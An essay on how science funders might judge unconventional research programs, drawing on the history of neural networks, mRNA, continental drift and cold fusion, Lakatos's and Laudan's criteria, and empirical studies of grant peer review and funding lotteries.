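Neural networks now have the advantage, and Hooker worries about its effect on their rivals. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and newer AI chips, which are tuned to multiply large tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind most language models. Chips that suit transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run.

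Hooker is right that the available hardware affects which ideas get considered. But she blames the long delay in recognizing neural networks largely on incompatible hardware, and price seems at least as important. The SX-3 was a vector computer, built to apply one operation to long lists of numbers, which is much of what a neural network needs. It was too expensive for anyone to lend to Hinton's students for nine months. The word "lottery" also suggests that the winner was merely lucky. Neural networks were lucky that video games were popular, but a method that keeps improving with more computing power has a real advantage over one that doesn't. Hooker concedes that it's hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

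### Why a general method looks worst at first

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that nearly everyone, himself included, underestimated neural networks because a very general method will look worse than its rivals while computers are weak.

Suppose two groups are trying to recognize objects with a slow computer and a few thousand photographs. One programs in what people know about edges and shapes. The other lets a network learn everything from the photographs. The first group will probably do better, because its knowledge makes up for the missing data, and it will then get the money and the students. The second group needs hundreds of failed experiments to discover how to train its network well, but it can't fund them because its results are poor. Its method might win with a thousand times more data and computing power,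 but nobody can run that comparison yet.

Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". The second group escapes the trap only when computers become cheap enough for it to run its experiments with almost no money. He thinks the trap was unavoidable, and that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s.

The preference for built-in knowledge lasted a long time. Around 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, the reviewers thought, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe this rejection in the prologue to a reprint of their paper and say that the networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

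### Does the argument explain the timing?

Gwern's argument fits the way neural networks finally won, when a small university team used cheap gaming hardware to produce a result that was hard to dispute. The argument also implies that spending would rise sharply after such a result, as it did. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that the computation used to train well-known AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement in chips. After that it doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years, while chips improved only about twofold in the same time. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

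OpenAI's figures also show that AI winters had little effect on the earlier trend. This is weak evidence that falling prices mattered more than funding decisions, because Sevilla and colleagues found just 19 systems from before 2010, and projects that never got funded couldn't appear among them.

Even with modest data and computers, neural networks were reading bank checks in the 1990s. Early that decade, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a small network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon at close to the level of the best humans. Its training took roughly 20 trillion operations, which a CDC 7600, a computer available in 1970, could have done in about a week. Researchers could have produced an impressive demonstration in 1970 if they had known how to train such networks.

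An early success of this kind would not have brought ImageNet forward by forty years, but it might have attracted people who would have found better training methods sooner, and many of those methods could be tested on small networks. Gwern grants that impressive results were possible on existing supercomputers years before 2012, but thinks nobody could have found the right techniques without cheap hardware for trial and error. His argument is convincing for the 1970s but less so for the 1990s, when better methods could have saved years.

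Deep learning was held back by a lack of conviction as well as a lack of hardware. Epoch AI calculates that 16 million GPUs of the kind used to train AlexNet, costing about $5 billion, could have trained a model the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, in three months. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern quotes Sutskever's view that once the data and computing power existed, the missing piece was "conviction". But nobody in 2012 had evidence that would have justified spending $5 billion on GPUs.

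Gwern's argument is a weak defense of other programs because it would also defend bad ones. Gwern expects a good general method to have poor results, little money and no proof until some later date, but bad methods look the same. He recognizes that early connectionists had no compelling answer to this objection, and in 2004 he was himself highly skeptical of the people who said that bigger networks on faster computers would be enough.

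### A test for the excuse

A program that is really waiting for a tool should be able to do three things:

1. Name the tool precisely enough for an outsider to tell when it has arrived.
2. Say in advance what the program will show once it has the tool.
3. Get better results as the tool improves, even while it is still inadequate.

Improvement is the hardest of these to fake, and a funder can check it without waiting for the finished tool.

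| | Names the tool | Predicts a result | Improves with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural networks, 1966** | A bigger machine, which was not the main thing missing | Recognizing people and translating speech | Not noticeably |
| **Neural networks, 1990** | Faster parallel computers | Success on large problems, with few details | Somewhat, on tasks such as reading digits |
| **Neural networks, 2012** | Faster GPUs and bigger datasets | Fewer errors on the same kind of task | Yes |
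| **Cold fusion, since 1993** | Palladium holding enough deuterium | More heat than chemistry can explain | No; the reported heat shrank |

Neural networks would have failed the test in the 1960s, and rightly, because even with a larger machine researchers would have had no good way to train hidden layers. By the early 1980s Hinton and others were arguing that networks needed massively parallel computers. They were right about the tool, but they had little evidence that large networks would do well on large problems.

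By 2012 the evidence was good. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Their network had already improved as they made it larger and trained it longer. Other researchers soon confirmed the prediction in the same contest.

This is a strict test, and neural networks would have passed it only years after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research bet on them in 2004. It can also miss true ideas altogether. Alfred Wegener could not have named the tool that vindicated continental drift, because nobody in his lifetime knew about the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. A program that fails the test may still be right, but its supporters need a better reason for funding it than a missing tool.

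Cold fusion does well on the first two parts but badly on the third. Better calorimeters and particle detectors should have made a real effect clearer, but the claimed heat dwindled. Supporters can still blame the difficulty of loading the palladium with deuterium, though that excuse is weaker now than it was in 1993.

### Should a funder pay for the tool or the program?

Whether a funder should pay for a missing tool depends largely on who else wants it. A funder who believed in neural networks in 1990 had little reason to pay for faster chips, since the computer industry was already spending far more on them than any research agency could. Developing one specialized chip might have used up the whole $33 million that the Pentagon planned to spend on neural networks, and gamers later paid for the development of a better one.

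In that situation it makes more sense to support a small group that keeps the method alive and prepares for the tool. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) similarly recommends that language researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which may also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Without such preparation, the work may have to be redone, as happened with Babbage. Hooker says no continuous path led from him to the modern computer, and engineers had to rediscover several of his main ideas a century later.

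If nobody else wants the tool, its full cost counts against the program. A program with an expected gain of $10 million can justify a $1 million grant to a few theorists, but not a $50 million chip that only they would use. Hooker thinks a lack of money for hardware with no immediate commercial use will remain the bottleneck for unusual ideas in computing, and she wants public and private funders to invest steadily in such hardware. Her case is strongest for hardware that could serve several programs. She also suggests developing better software for testing how an algorithm performs on different kinds of machine, which would be cheaper.

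Shared datasets and measuring instruments are often the best things to fund, because they are useful whichever program turns out to be right. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the runner-up trained on the same photographs as the neural network that won. If neural networks had been a dead end, results on ImageNet would have shown that too, so a funder who expected them to fail could still have paid for the dataset.

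## Can Lakatos's test pick out the promising programs in advance?

Imre Lakatos's test, which is whether a program makes new predictions that come true, does not reliably pick out promising programs in advance. A funder who had applied it to six disputed cases, using only what people knew at the time, would have misjudged four of them, including neural networks twice. Lakatos wanted funders to act on the test, though he did not offer it as a forecast.

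### What scientists do when a prediction fails

A failed prediction counts against a program's hard core and its protective belt together, so scientists have to decide which to blame. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines astronomers who track planets around a distant radio star and find them in positions that conflict with a theory of gravity. The astronomers could give up the theory or decide that they had misunderstood how radio telescopes work, and the observations alone don't determine which they should do.

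When a prediction fails, scientists in a program use two rules to decide what to blame. The negative heuristic forbids them to blame the hard core. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for revising and extending the protective belt. For Newtonians, the plan included looking for undiscovered planets and checking how the atmosphere bends light. A good plan gives scientists a list of problems to work through, so they can leave some failures unexplained for years in the meantime. Lakatos thought this was reasonable. Newton could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published his theory, and physicists were right to keep working on the theory anyway.

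To be progressive, a program has to meet two conditions:

1. Each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor the rival programs predict.
2. Observations confirm at least some of these predictions.

A program that fails either condition is degenerating. Easy successes don't count, so dropping another stone does not strengthen Newton's theory. Lakatos also rated programs lower if they made correct predictions only through a series of unrelated patches, because their success did not come from the program's plan.

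At first, Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact. By that rule, Einstein got no credit for explaining the long-known shift in Mercury's orbit. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Under the amendment, a known fact also counts if no rival program predicts it and the program's founders did not design its core to explain it. Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, so the shift in Mercury's orbit counted in its favor.

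### Halley's comet and Marxism

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) gives Halley's comet as an example of success. When Newton published his theory of gravity, many people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, and Johannes Kepler had held that they travel in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets follow long ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of one comet, which reappeared after both men were dead. Lakatos exaggerates when he writes that Halley calculated the time "to the minute". Halley gave only a rough date, about 1758, but no rival theory could offer even that.

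Lakatos's example of a failing program is Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized country, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. These predictions were bold, but Lakatos counted all of them as false. Marxists explained each failure after the event. For example, they attributed workers' rising living standards to imperialism and found reasons why the revolution had come first to industrially backward Russia. Lakatos complained that they had "cooked up" these explanations to protect the theory, and that none led to a successful new prediction.

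Lakatos had personal reasons to choose Marxism as an example. He had helped to build the Stalinist state in Hungary, spent more than three years as its prisoner, and fled in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that he wanted a criterion that would class Soviet Marxism as unscientific. His charge could still be right, but the example is weak evidence for his test because, under Zahar's rule, a fact doesn't support a theory that was designed to explain it.

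### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos wrote that young programs deserve lenient treatment because they may take decades to make successful predictions, and that a degenerating program "lagging badly behind" may still make a comeback.

Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this concession leaves the test with no practical force. Without a time limit, a scientist can always say that the bad years are the start of a longer period of progress, so no program ever fails the test. Any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament".

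The cases show how hard it would be to choose a time limit. Neural networks took 17 years to recover after 1969, and about as long again after the mid-1990s. Continental drift took more than 50. A 20-year limit would have let work on neural networks continue and ended work on cold fusion in 2009, but it would also have ended work on continental drift in 1932. A limit long enough for continental drift would still allow work on cold fusion today.

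Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with telling scientists what to do about it. Scientists may stay with a program even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit its poor record. He wrote that playing a risky game is rational and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

Feyerabend was not satisfied. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts his point, a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest anyone isn't really a police force. Lakatos planned a full reply but died in 1974 without writing it. His surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many joking threats to demolish him but no developed counterargument.

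The honest public record Lakatos asks for is useful even without enforcement. Cold fusion's supporters, for example, would have been easier to evaluate if they had kept a list of their predictions and the results. But such a record doesn't help funders decide which programs to support.

### Should foundations refuse?

In a note replying to Feyerabend and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Lakatos wrote that people who stick to a degenerating program can do so "mostly only in private". He said editors should reject their papers, which will usually just restate the position or explain away the evidence against it, and research foundations "should refuse money". He added in a footnote that such decisions would be open to dispute, would need common sense, and should allow for appeals.

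This fits poorly with the rest of his reply. He had answered Feyerabend that a philosopher should judge programs and leave the advice to others, yet he was now advising editors and foundations. And if one scientist may rationally stake a career on a losing program, it is hard to see why a foundation could not rationally risk one of its hundreds of grants on it. The advice makes more sense for journals than for foundations, which pay for work that nobody has done yet. An editor judges finished work, and a paper that only explains away old failures may have nothing new in it.

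Following this advice in the 1970s would have done little to hold back neural networks, because funders had already lost interest in learning machines. Paul Werbos did not need a large grant to work out backpropagation. The researchers who did get money later in the decade were studying human thought, so a reviewer would have judged them as psychologists.

The advice would have done more harm in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to fund Geoffrey Hinton's group. Neural networks were losing to support vector machines, and a foundation following Lakatos would have refused. The researchers would have lost their meetings and summer schools, and perhaps some of their students. Cheap graphics processors and large collections of photographs would have arrived anyway, so a refusal would probably have delayed progress rather than prevented it, though nobody can say for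 how long.

Working "in private" is also easier in some fields than in others. A mathematician needs little more than a salary, and by 2012 a graduate student could train a competition-winning neural network on two gaming graphics cards. But Katalin Karikó could not have made and tested mRNA at home. Lakatos's rule would therefore most hinder programs that need laboratories, whether or not their ideas are worse.

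### Laudan's rate of progress

Larry Laudan's rule for pursuit avoids some of these difficulties. Under this rule, scientists pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. He had a separate rule for acceptance, which favors the theories that have solved the most problems overall. In *Lecture 14* (2020), from an introductory course on the philosophy of science, Peter Godfrey-Smith compares the two measures to speed and distance covered. Suppose an established theory has solved a hundred problems, but only one of them this year, while a newcomer has solved five, all this year. A scientist could accept the established theory and still work on the newcomer. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is right, and adds that it may also matter whether a program is speeding up.

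The rule gives credit for solving old problems, so continental drift does better under it than under Lakatos's original test. By 1930 Alfred Wegener's theory had accounted for fossils, rock formations and ancient climates, while the theory of a shrinking Earth kept running into difficulties. The rule also applies easily to technology, because making a machine work counts as solving a problem.

But as *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* points out, someone has to count the problems and decide how much each one matters. When Karikó and Drew Weissman stopped mRNA from triggering the immune sensors, that could count as solving one chemical puzzle or a third of what stood between mRNA and a medicine, and the rate changes a great deal depending on which we choose.

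Small programs would do better if a funder measured progress per dollar. Karikó and Weissman, working in a field that most people ignored, overcame a major obstacle with help from a grant that paid about $400,000 in 2003, which is a lot of progress for the money. But this measure would be erratic, because in a group of two or three people a single result, even a mistaken one, can raise the rate from zero to very high.

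Laudan's rule would still have given the wrong answer about neural networks. Marvin Denicoff, the Navy official who thought a field makes most of its progress in its first few years, reasoned in much the same way. A funder who follows the current rate of progress will join a field during its boom and leave during its slump. By this measure, neural networks looked best in the late 1980s and poor in 1969 and 2005, when support was scarce and extra support might have made more difference.

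### Scoring six cases

Kuhn demanded criteria that people could use "at the time". The table applies Lakatos's original test on that basis. It counts a published experiment as confirmation unless other scientists had already shown it to be wrong. "Vindicated" means the program later reached any grade of vindication.

| Program and date | New prediction | Confirmed by then? | Score | Vindicated? | Was the score a good guide? |
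|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural networks, 1969** | Machines will recognize people and translate speech | No | Degenerating | Yes | No |
| **Neural networks, 2005** | Large networks will do well on large problems | No | Degenerating | Yes | No |
| **mRNA, 2005** | Altered building blocks will keep RNA from triggering immune sensors | Yes | Progressive | Yes | Yes |
| **Continental drift, 1930** | Little beyond facts already known | No | Degenerating | Yes | No |
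| **Cold fusion, 1995** | Fusion in palladium will leave neutrons or helium | No | Degenerating | No | Yes |
| **Parapsychology, 2011** | People can respond to events that have not happened yet | Yes | Progressive | No | No |

Neural networks score low on Lakatos's test in 1969. Frank Rosenblatt's predictions were bold enough, but the machines were not getting much closer to fulfilling them, and nobody could train several layers. The low score was a fair description of the field at the time, and it misleads only if a funder treats it as a forecast.

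By 2005, neural networks had been reading bank checks for almost ten years, which was a real success. But Lakatos compares programs with their rivals, and support vector machines usually did as well or better on the data of the time. Nobody had yet properly tested the prediction about large networks. Hinton's method for training deep networks came out in 2006, so a reviewer in 2007 might have judged the program more favorably.

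In their 2005 mRNA paper, Karikó and Weissman confirmed a new prediction that came from their idea about the immune sensors. This is what Lakatos asked for, but to apply his test, a funder would have had to notice a paper that few people read.

In 1930, Wegener's theory of continental drift mostly explained things that geologists already knew. Arthur Holmes had proposed that circulating rock inside the Earth moved the continents, which answered the objection that nothing could move them, but nobody could yet check his idea. A defender could fairly add that the rival theories were degenerating too, so geologists had nothing better to switch to.

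*Cold fusion, 1995.* Physicists had looked for neutrons and helium in the amounts that the claimed heat required and had not found them. Supporters then suggested that the metal absorbs the energy without the usual radiation, which resembles the after-the-fact explanations Lakatos disliked in Marxism. This case is the closest call in the table because by 1993 several groups had reported that heat appears only when the palladium holds enough deuterium, which a supporter could count as a confirmed prediction. That claim doesn't count here because it began as an explanation of why other laboratories had failed.

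Parapsychology met both of Lakatos's conditions in 2011, when Daryl Bem published evidence in a leading journal for an effect that no rival theory predicted. The failed replications came later. Parapsychologists may have had no theory from which the prediction followed, but the conditions don't require one.

### Why the errors are hard to fix

The test was a poor guide in four cases out of six. In three of them it underrated a program that later succeeded, and in the fourth it overrated one that failed.

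The test still misjudges four of the six cases if we count a prediction as confirmed only when people outside the program have confirmed it. This change corrects the classification of parapsychology, but it misclassifies mRNA research as degenerating in 2005, when only Karikó and Weissman's group had the result. All six programs now come out as degenerating, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

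Waiting a few years helps more. By 2008 Luigi Warren at Harvard had found that the modified RNA solved his problem, and in 2012 Jeff Galak and his colleagues reported that they could not repeat Bem's results. A funder who paid for independent replications straight away might have learned the same things sooner, and both experiments were cheap compared with what was at stake.

Continental drift could pass Lakatos's test under Zahar's amendment. If Wegener designed his theory to explain the coastlines and fossils, the evidence of ancient climates counts as a new success. If we apply this amendment and allow a few years for outside confirmation, only the two scores for neural networks remain wrong.

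That result is much weaker than it looks. With only six cases, all with known outcomes, and several adjustable rules, someone could adjust the rules until the answers came out right, which is what Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing. The cases are also famous, and most were vindicated, so four errors in six is weak evidence of how often the test would fail on ordinary grant proposals. A test that tends to be pessimistic would do better on a list that included more forgotten failures.

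In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, applied the test to a dispute that was still open, over why groups differ in their average IQ scores. He judged the environmental program to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of massive gains in IQ scores between generations. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the difference. This doesn't show that environment explains every difference between groups, but it put the supposedly degenerating program ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the episode "at least a bit embarrassing" for the method.

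It may even be hard to tell in advance what a program contains. Lakatos admitted that historians often can't tell until later. He thought electron spin belonged in Niels Bohr's program for explaining the atom, although Bohr may not have thought of it when he began in 1913. A funder judging the program that year could not have taken spin into account.

Progress doesn't guarantee truth either. Lakatos wrote that with enough resourcefulness and luck, scientists can defend any theory "progressively" for a long time, "even if it is false".

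### Machines

Lakatos designed his test for theories about nature, but neural networks are mainly a way of building things, and a network isn't true or false. Its builders can predict that it will perform some task, but they can also choose a task that suits it, as Rosenblatt's group did when it demonstrated a machine that told left from right.

Success on a task set by someone else is a better substitute for a new prediction. The method's builders should not have seen the test examples, and rival methods should attempt the same task. The ImageNet contest met these conditions, which is why its 2012 result persuaded people so quickly.

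Engineers can also borrow Zahar's idea and give extra credit when a method works on something its inventors did not design it for. Backpropagation was first used to forecast nationalism, and later to pronounce English, read checks and play backgammon. By 2005 that record gave a funder a reason to keep supporting a small group, though not a decisive one, because support vector machines were versatile too. In 1969 there was no such record to consult.

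### Theorems

Mathematical programs fit the test even less well, because a correct proof needs no experiment to confirm it. A program could produce correct theorems for decades without achieving anything that anybody wanted.

Lakatos faced this problem when he criticized Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic for measuring how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and some of the solutions raised even smaller ones. Carnap and his followers solved enough of them to appear productive, but their work drifted from the question of how facts support real theories to technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos called this kind of shift degenerating because the researchers were solving only problems they had created.

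A funder can use this idea by writing down the original question and checking every few years whether the new theorems bear on it. Lakatos allowed researchers to change the question if the new one was more interesting, which is sensible but leaves a lot to personal judgment. Most philosophers at the time thought Carnap had better arguments than his main critic, Karl Popper, and Lakatos was trying to show that they were wrong.

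Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics suggests a less subjective check. He studied a formula which says that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Mathematicians can save the formula by ruling that such solids don't count. If they do this for every counterexample, they are left with the theorem that the formula holds for solids that obey it, which is true but empty. They may also exclude too much. Ruling out every solid with a hole, for example, would exclude a cube with a square tunnel through it, which obeys the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). It is more productive to look for a relationship that covers every solid. A funder can therefore ask an outside mathematician whether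 a program's theorems have come to cover more cases over the years or have survived by excluding them.

The most convincing sign that a program is promising is that people outside it start using its results for their own purposes, but this can happen late and by accident. A reviewer in 1980 could have classified Roger Penrose's non-repeating tiles as recreational mathematics, a few years before physicists needed the same kind of geometry to explain Dan Shechtman's alloy.

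## Do grant reviewers turn down unusual work too often?

Grant reviewers seem to mark down the most unusual proposals, but estimates of the penalty vary widely, and nobody has shown how many rejected ideas were good. Chance matters at least as much, because reviewers who read the same proposal often disagree. Several funders now award some grants by lottery, but they have not tested whether this helps unusual work.

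*Choose Your Moments* notes that agencies usually ask several scientists to score each proposal and then judge it by the simple average. Katalin Karikó's rejected applications show that reviewers can miss an important idea, but one career can't show how often they do.

### A randomized experiment at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran the best-known experiment on this question at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

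Because the assignment was random, the experiment could show whether evaluators treat work close to their own differently. The evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant ones did, perhaps because experts notice more flaws. This may not hold everywhere. Stafford reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that reviewers' expertise made no difference to their scores in a recent trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder.

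A librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of 21 million articles. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, roughly one standard deviation. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

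The 2.67 figure is much less secure than the result about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for each proposal's topic, its length and the applicant's record. Without these adjustments the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They argue that the adjustments explain so much of the variation in scores that little else could be causing the penalty. But they had the necessary information for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. That is a small number for separating the effects of novelty and topic when each proposal has about a dozen keywords. Boudreau and colleagues also admit that the novel proposals may really have been worth less on average.

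### Evidence from real grant decisions

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a much larger record of decisions. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied whether scientists with riskier projects were less likely to get their grants renewed. Their data covered 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, according to Azoulay's 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution. They measured risk in four ways, including whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work and whether the project stood out from others in its field. By all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. The gap was larger for new investigators than for established ones.

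The study's main weakness is that everyone in it had already won a grant. Azoulay's essay proposes using NIH's application records to check whether first-time applicants face the same penalty. Reviewers deciding on a renewal can also see what the first grant produced, so part of the penalty may be a response to disappointing results.

Studies in Europe reach similar conclusions. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes evidence that the European Research Council penalizes high-risk proposals and that a Swiss program gave lower ratings to scientists whose past work was more novel. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant review. The penalty is probably real, because studies from different countries using different methods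 agree, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is a mistake.

### Novel papers succeed late and elsewhere

One reason to think this is partly a mistake is what happens to novel work after publication. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examined 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 across all fields. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields.

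Citation counts varied more for highly novel articles than for others. Highly novel articles were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent in the long run, but less likely to be there after a few years. The extra citations came from other fields rather than their own, and the articles typically appeared in less prestigious journals than expected. A funder who counts recent citations, or who consults only specialists in the applicant's own field, will therefore tend to undervalue this kind of work. Karikó and Drew Weissman's 2005 paper on modified mRNA followed a similar pattern.

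The study shows that excessive caution by peer evaluators would be harmful. It did not observe any evaluators, so it does not show that they are "often overly cautious", although *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents that as the study's finding. The sample also contains only published articles. It leaves out novel projects that produced nothing worth publishing, so it probably makes novelty look more promising than it is.

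### Do good scores predict good research?

The strongest evidence in favor of grant review comes from the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha. In 2015 they compared the percentile scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among grants in the same field and year whose holders had similar records, those scored about ten points worse produced 7 percent fewer papers and 15 percent fewer citations. The difference was larger for exceptional work, with 22 percent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 percent. This counts against the idea that reviewers reward only safe, mediocre projects.

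Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and came to a much less favorable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

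Both analyses can be right, because citations vary enormously from one grant to the next. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fang and colleagues' own figures imply that a score ten points worse goes with about 96 fewer citations on average. That difference is useful to an agency choosing thousands of grants but almost no help in deciding between two good proposals.

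Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they provide little evidence about rejected work. The 2009 economic stimulus happened to provide a little more, because the extra money allowed NIH's heart and lung institute to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected, alongside 458 that had met its usual standard. Haining Wang recounts that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars. The institute had probably been turning away good projects. But most of the 165 were near misses, so the result is little guide to proposals that reviewers thought were hopeless.

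### How much depends on the choice of reviewers?

Different reviewers would often have chosen different winners. An Australian study that Haining Wang cites simulated how 2,705 applications would have fared with other reviewers. In the simulations, 59 percent of the 620 actual winners sometimes lost, and only 9 percent of all applications won every time.

The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to American science funding, cites a study in which different reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.) Averaging more scores helps. If r is the correlation between two reviewers, the reliability of an average over k reviewers is

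kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and nine give 0.69. The UK government's Metascience Unit found very similar values in practice, with agreement rising from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine (*A year in metascience (2025)*).

Stafford doubts the formula's assumption that reviewers are all trying to judge the same thing. In the Volkswagen trial, which he helped evaluate, no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. He suspects that some reviewers care most about methods, others about possible impact, and others about what could go wrong.

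Disagreement can hurt unusual proposals even if no reviewer is biased against them. The Good Science Project's source found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55 percent to 25 percent, even if the other reviews were good. As an extreme case, suppose a panel funds only proposals that all three reviewers like. A safe proposal that nine in ten scientists would like passes 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while one that half of them would like passes about 12 percent of the time. Whether this is a good rule depends on whether the doubters are usually right or a divided panel is a sign of promise.

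### Golden tickets

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers this power in one program since 2017. The US National Science Foundation proposes trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request. Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use the tickets. In one set of 239 unfunded Swiss proposals, 22 percent had at least one reviewer whose score was high enough for funding.

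Haining Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as choosing at random. Choosing the papers with the next-best average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points in later citations.

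This is the best evidence so far on whether a lone enthusiast knows something the panel doesn't, and it seems that they don't. But these reviewers judged finished papers, whereas grant reviewers judge work that hasn't been done yet. They also had no actual tickets, and a reviewer with only one might choose more carefully than when giving a high score. The main comparison counted only two years of citations, and Jian Wang and colleagues found that novel work looks weakest over such a short period. Counting citations over longer periods did not improve the results for the enthusiasts' choices, although even the oldest papers were less than ten years old.

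Officials with more freedom may be able to make better use of disagreement among reviewers. Program directors at ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, can overrule their reviewers and tend to pick proposals that divided them. A study of their choices found no significant drop in the projects' short-term performance. Li and Agha's data contain a similar hint. About 1 percent of the NIH grants had scores worse than 50, so officials must have made an exception to fund them. These grants did better than their scores predicted.

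### Lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder might as well draw lots among them. Fang and colleagues recommend this for NIH. Usually, reviewers remove the proposals below a certain standard and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used this method. It criticizes the method because it can pick a proposal over a clearly better one.

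Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) avoids the worst of this problem by funding the top proposals outright and drawing lots only among the next tier. NERC (2025) compared about 600 applications from before it introduced the lottery with about 600 from afterwards to see whether the change had reduced differences in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability. The differences were somewhat smaller, but this could have been due to chance. NERC did not examine whether the winning projects were more novel or the research was better.

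NERC's explanation for the small effect also applies to unusual ideas. Reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw, so a strange idea that they think falls below the standard has no chance of being picked. A lottery is therefore most useful to unusual proposals that reviewers already consider respectable.

Lotteries may have more effect on who applies. After four rounds of the British Academy's lottery for grants of up to £10,000, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). People with unconventional ideas might also be more willing to apply, but the interim results cover applicants' backgrounds, not their ideas.

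New Zealand's grant lottery allowed researchers to test whether winning a grant makes a scientist more productive. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years and found no clear difference between winners and losers in publications or citations. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The UK Metascience Unit, which ran simulations and trials of its own, concluded that the evidence is too weak to call lotteries a highly effective tool.

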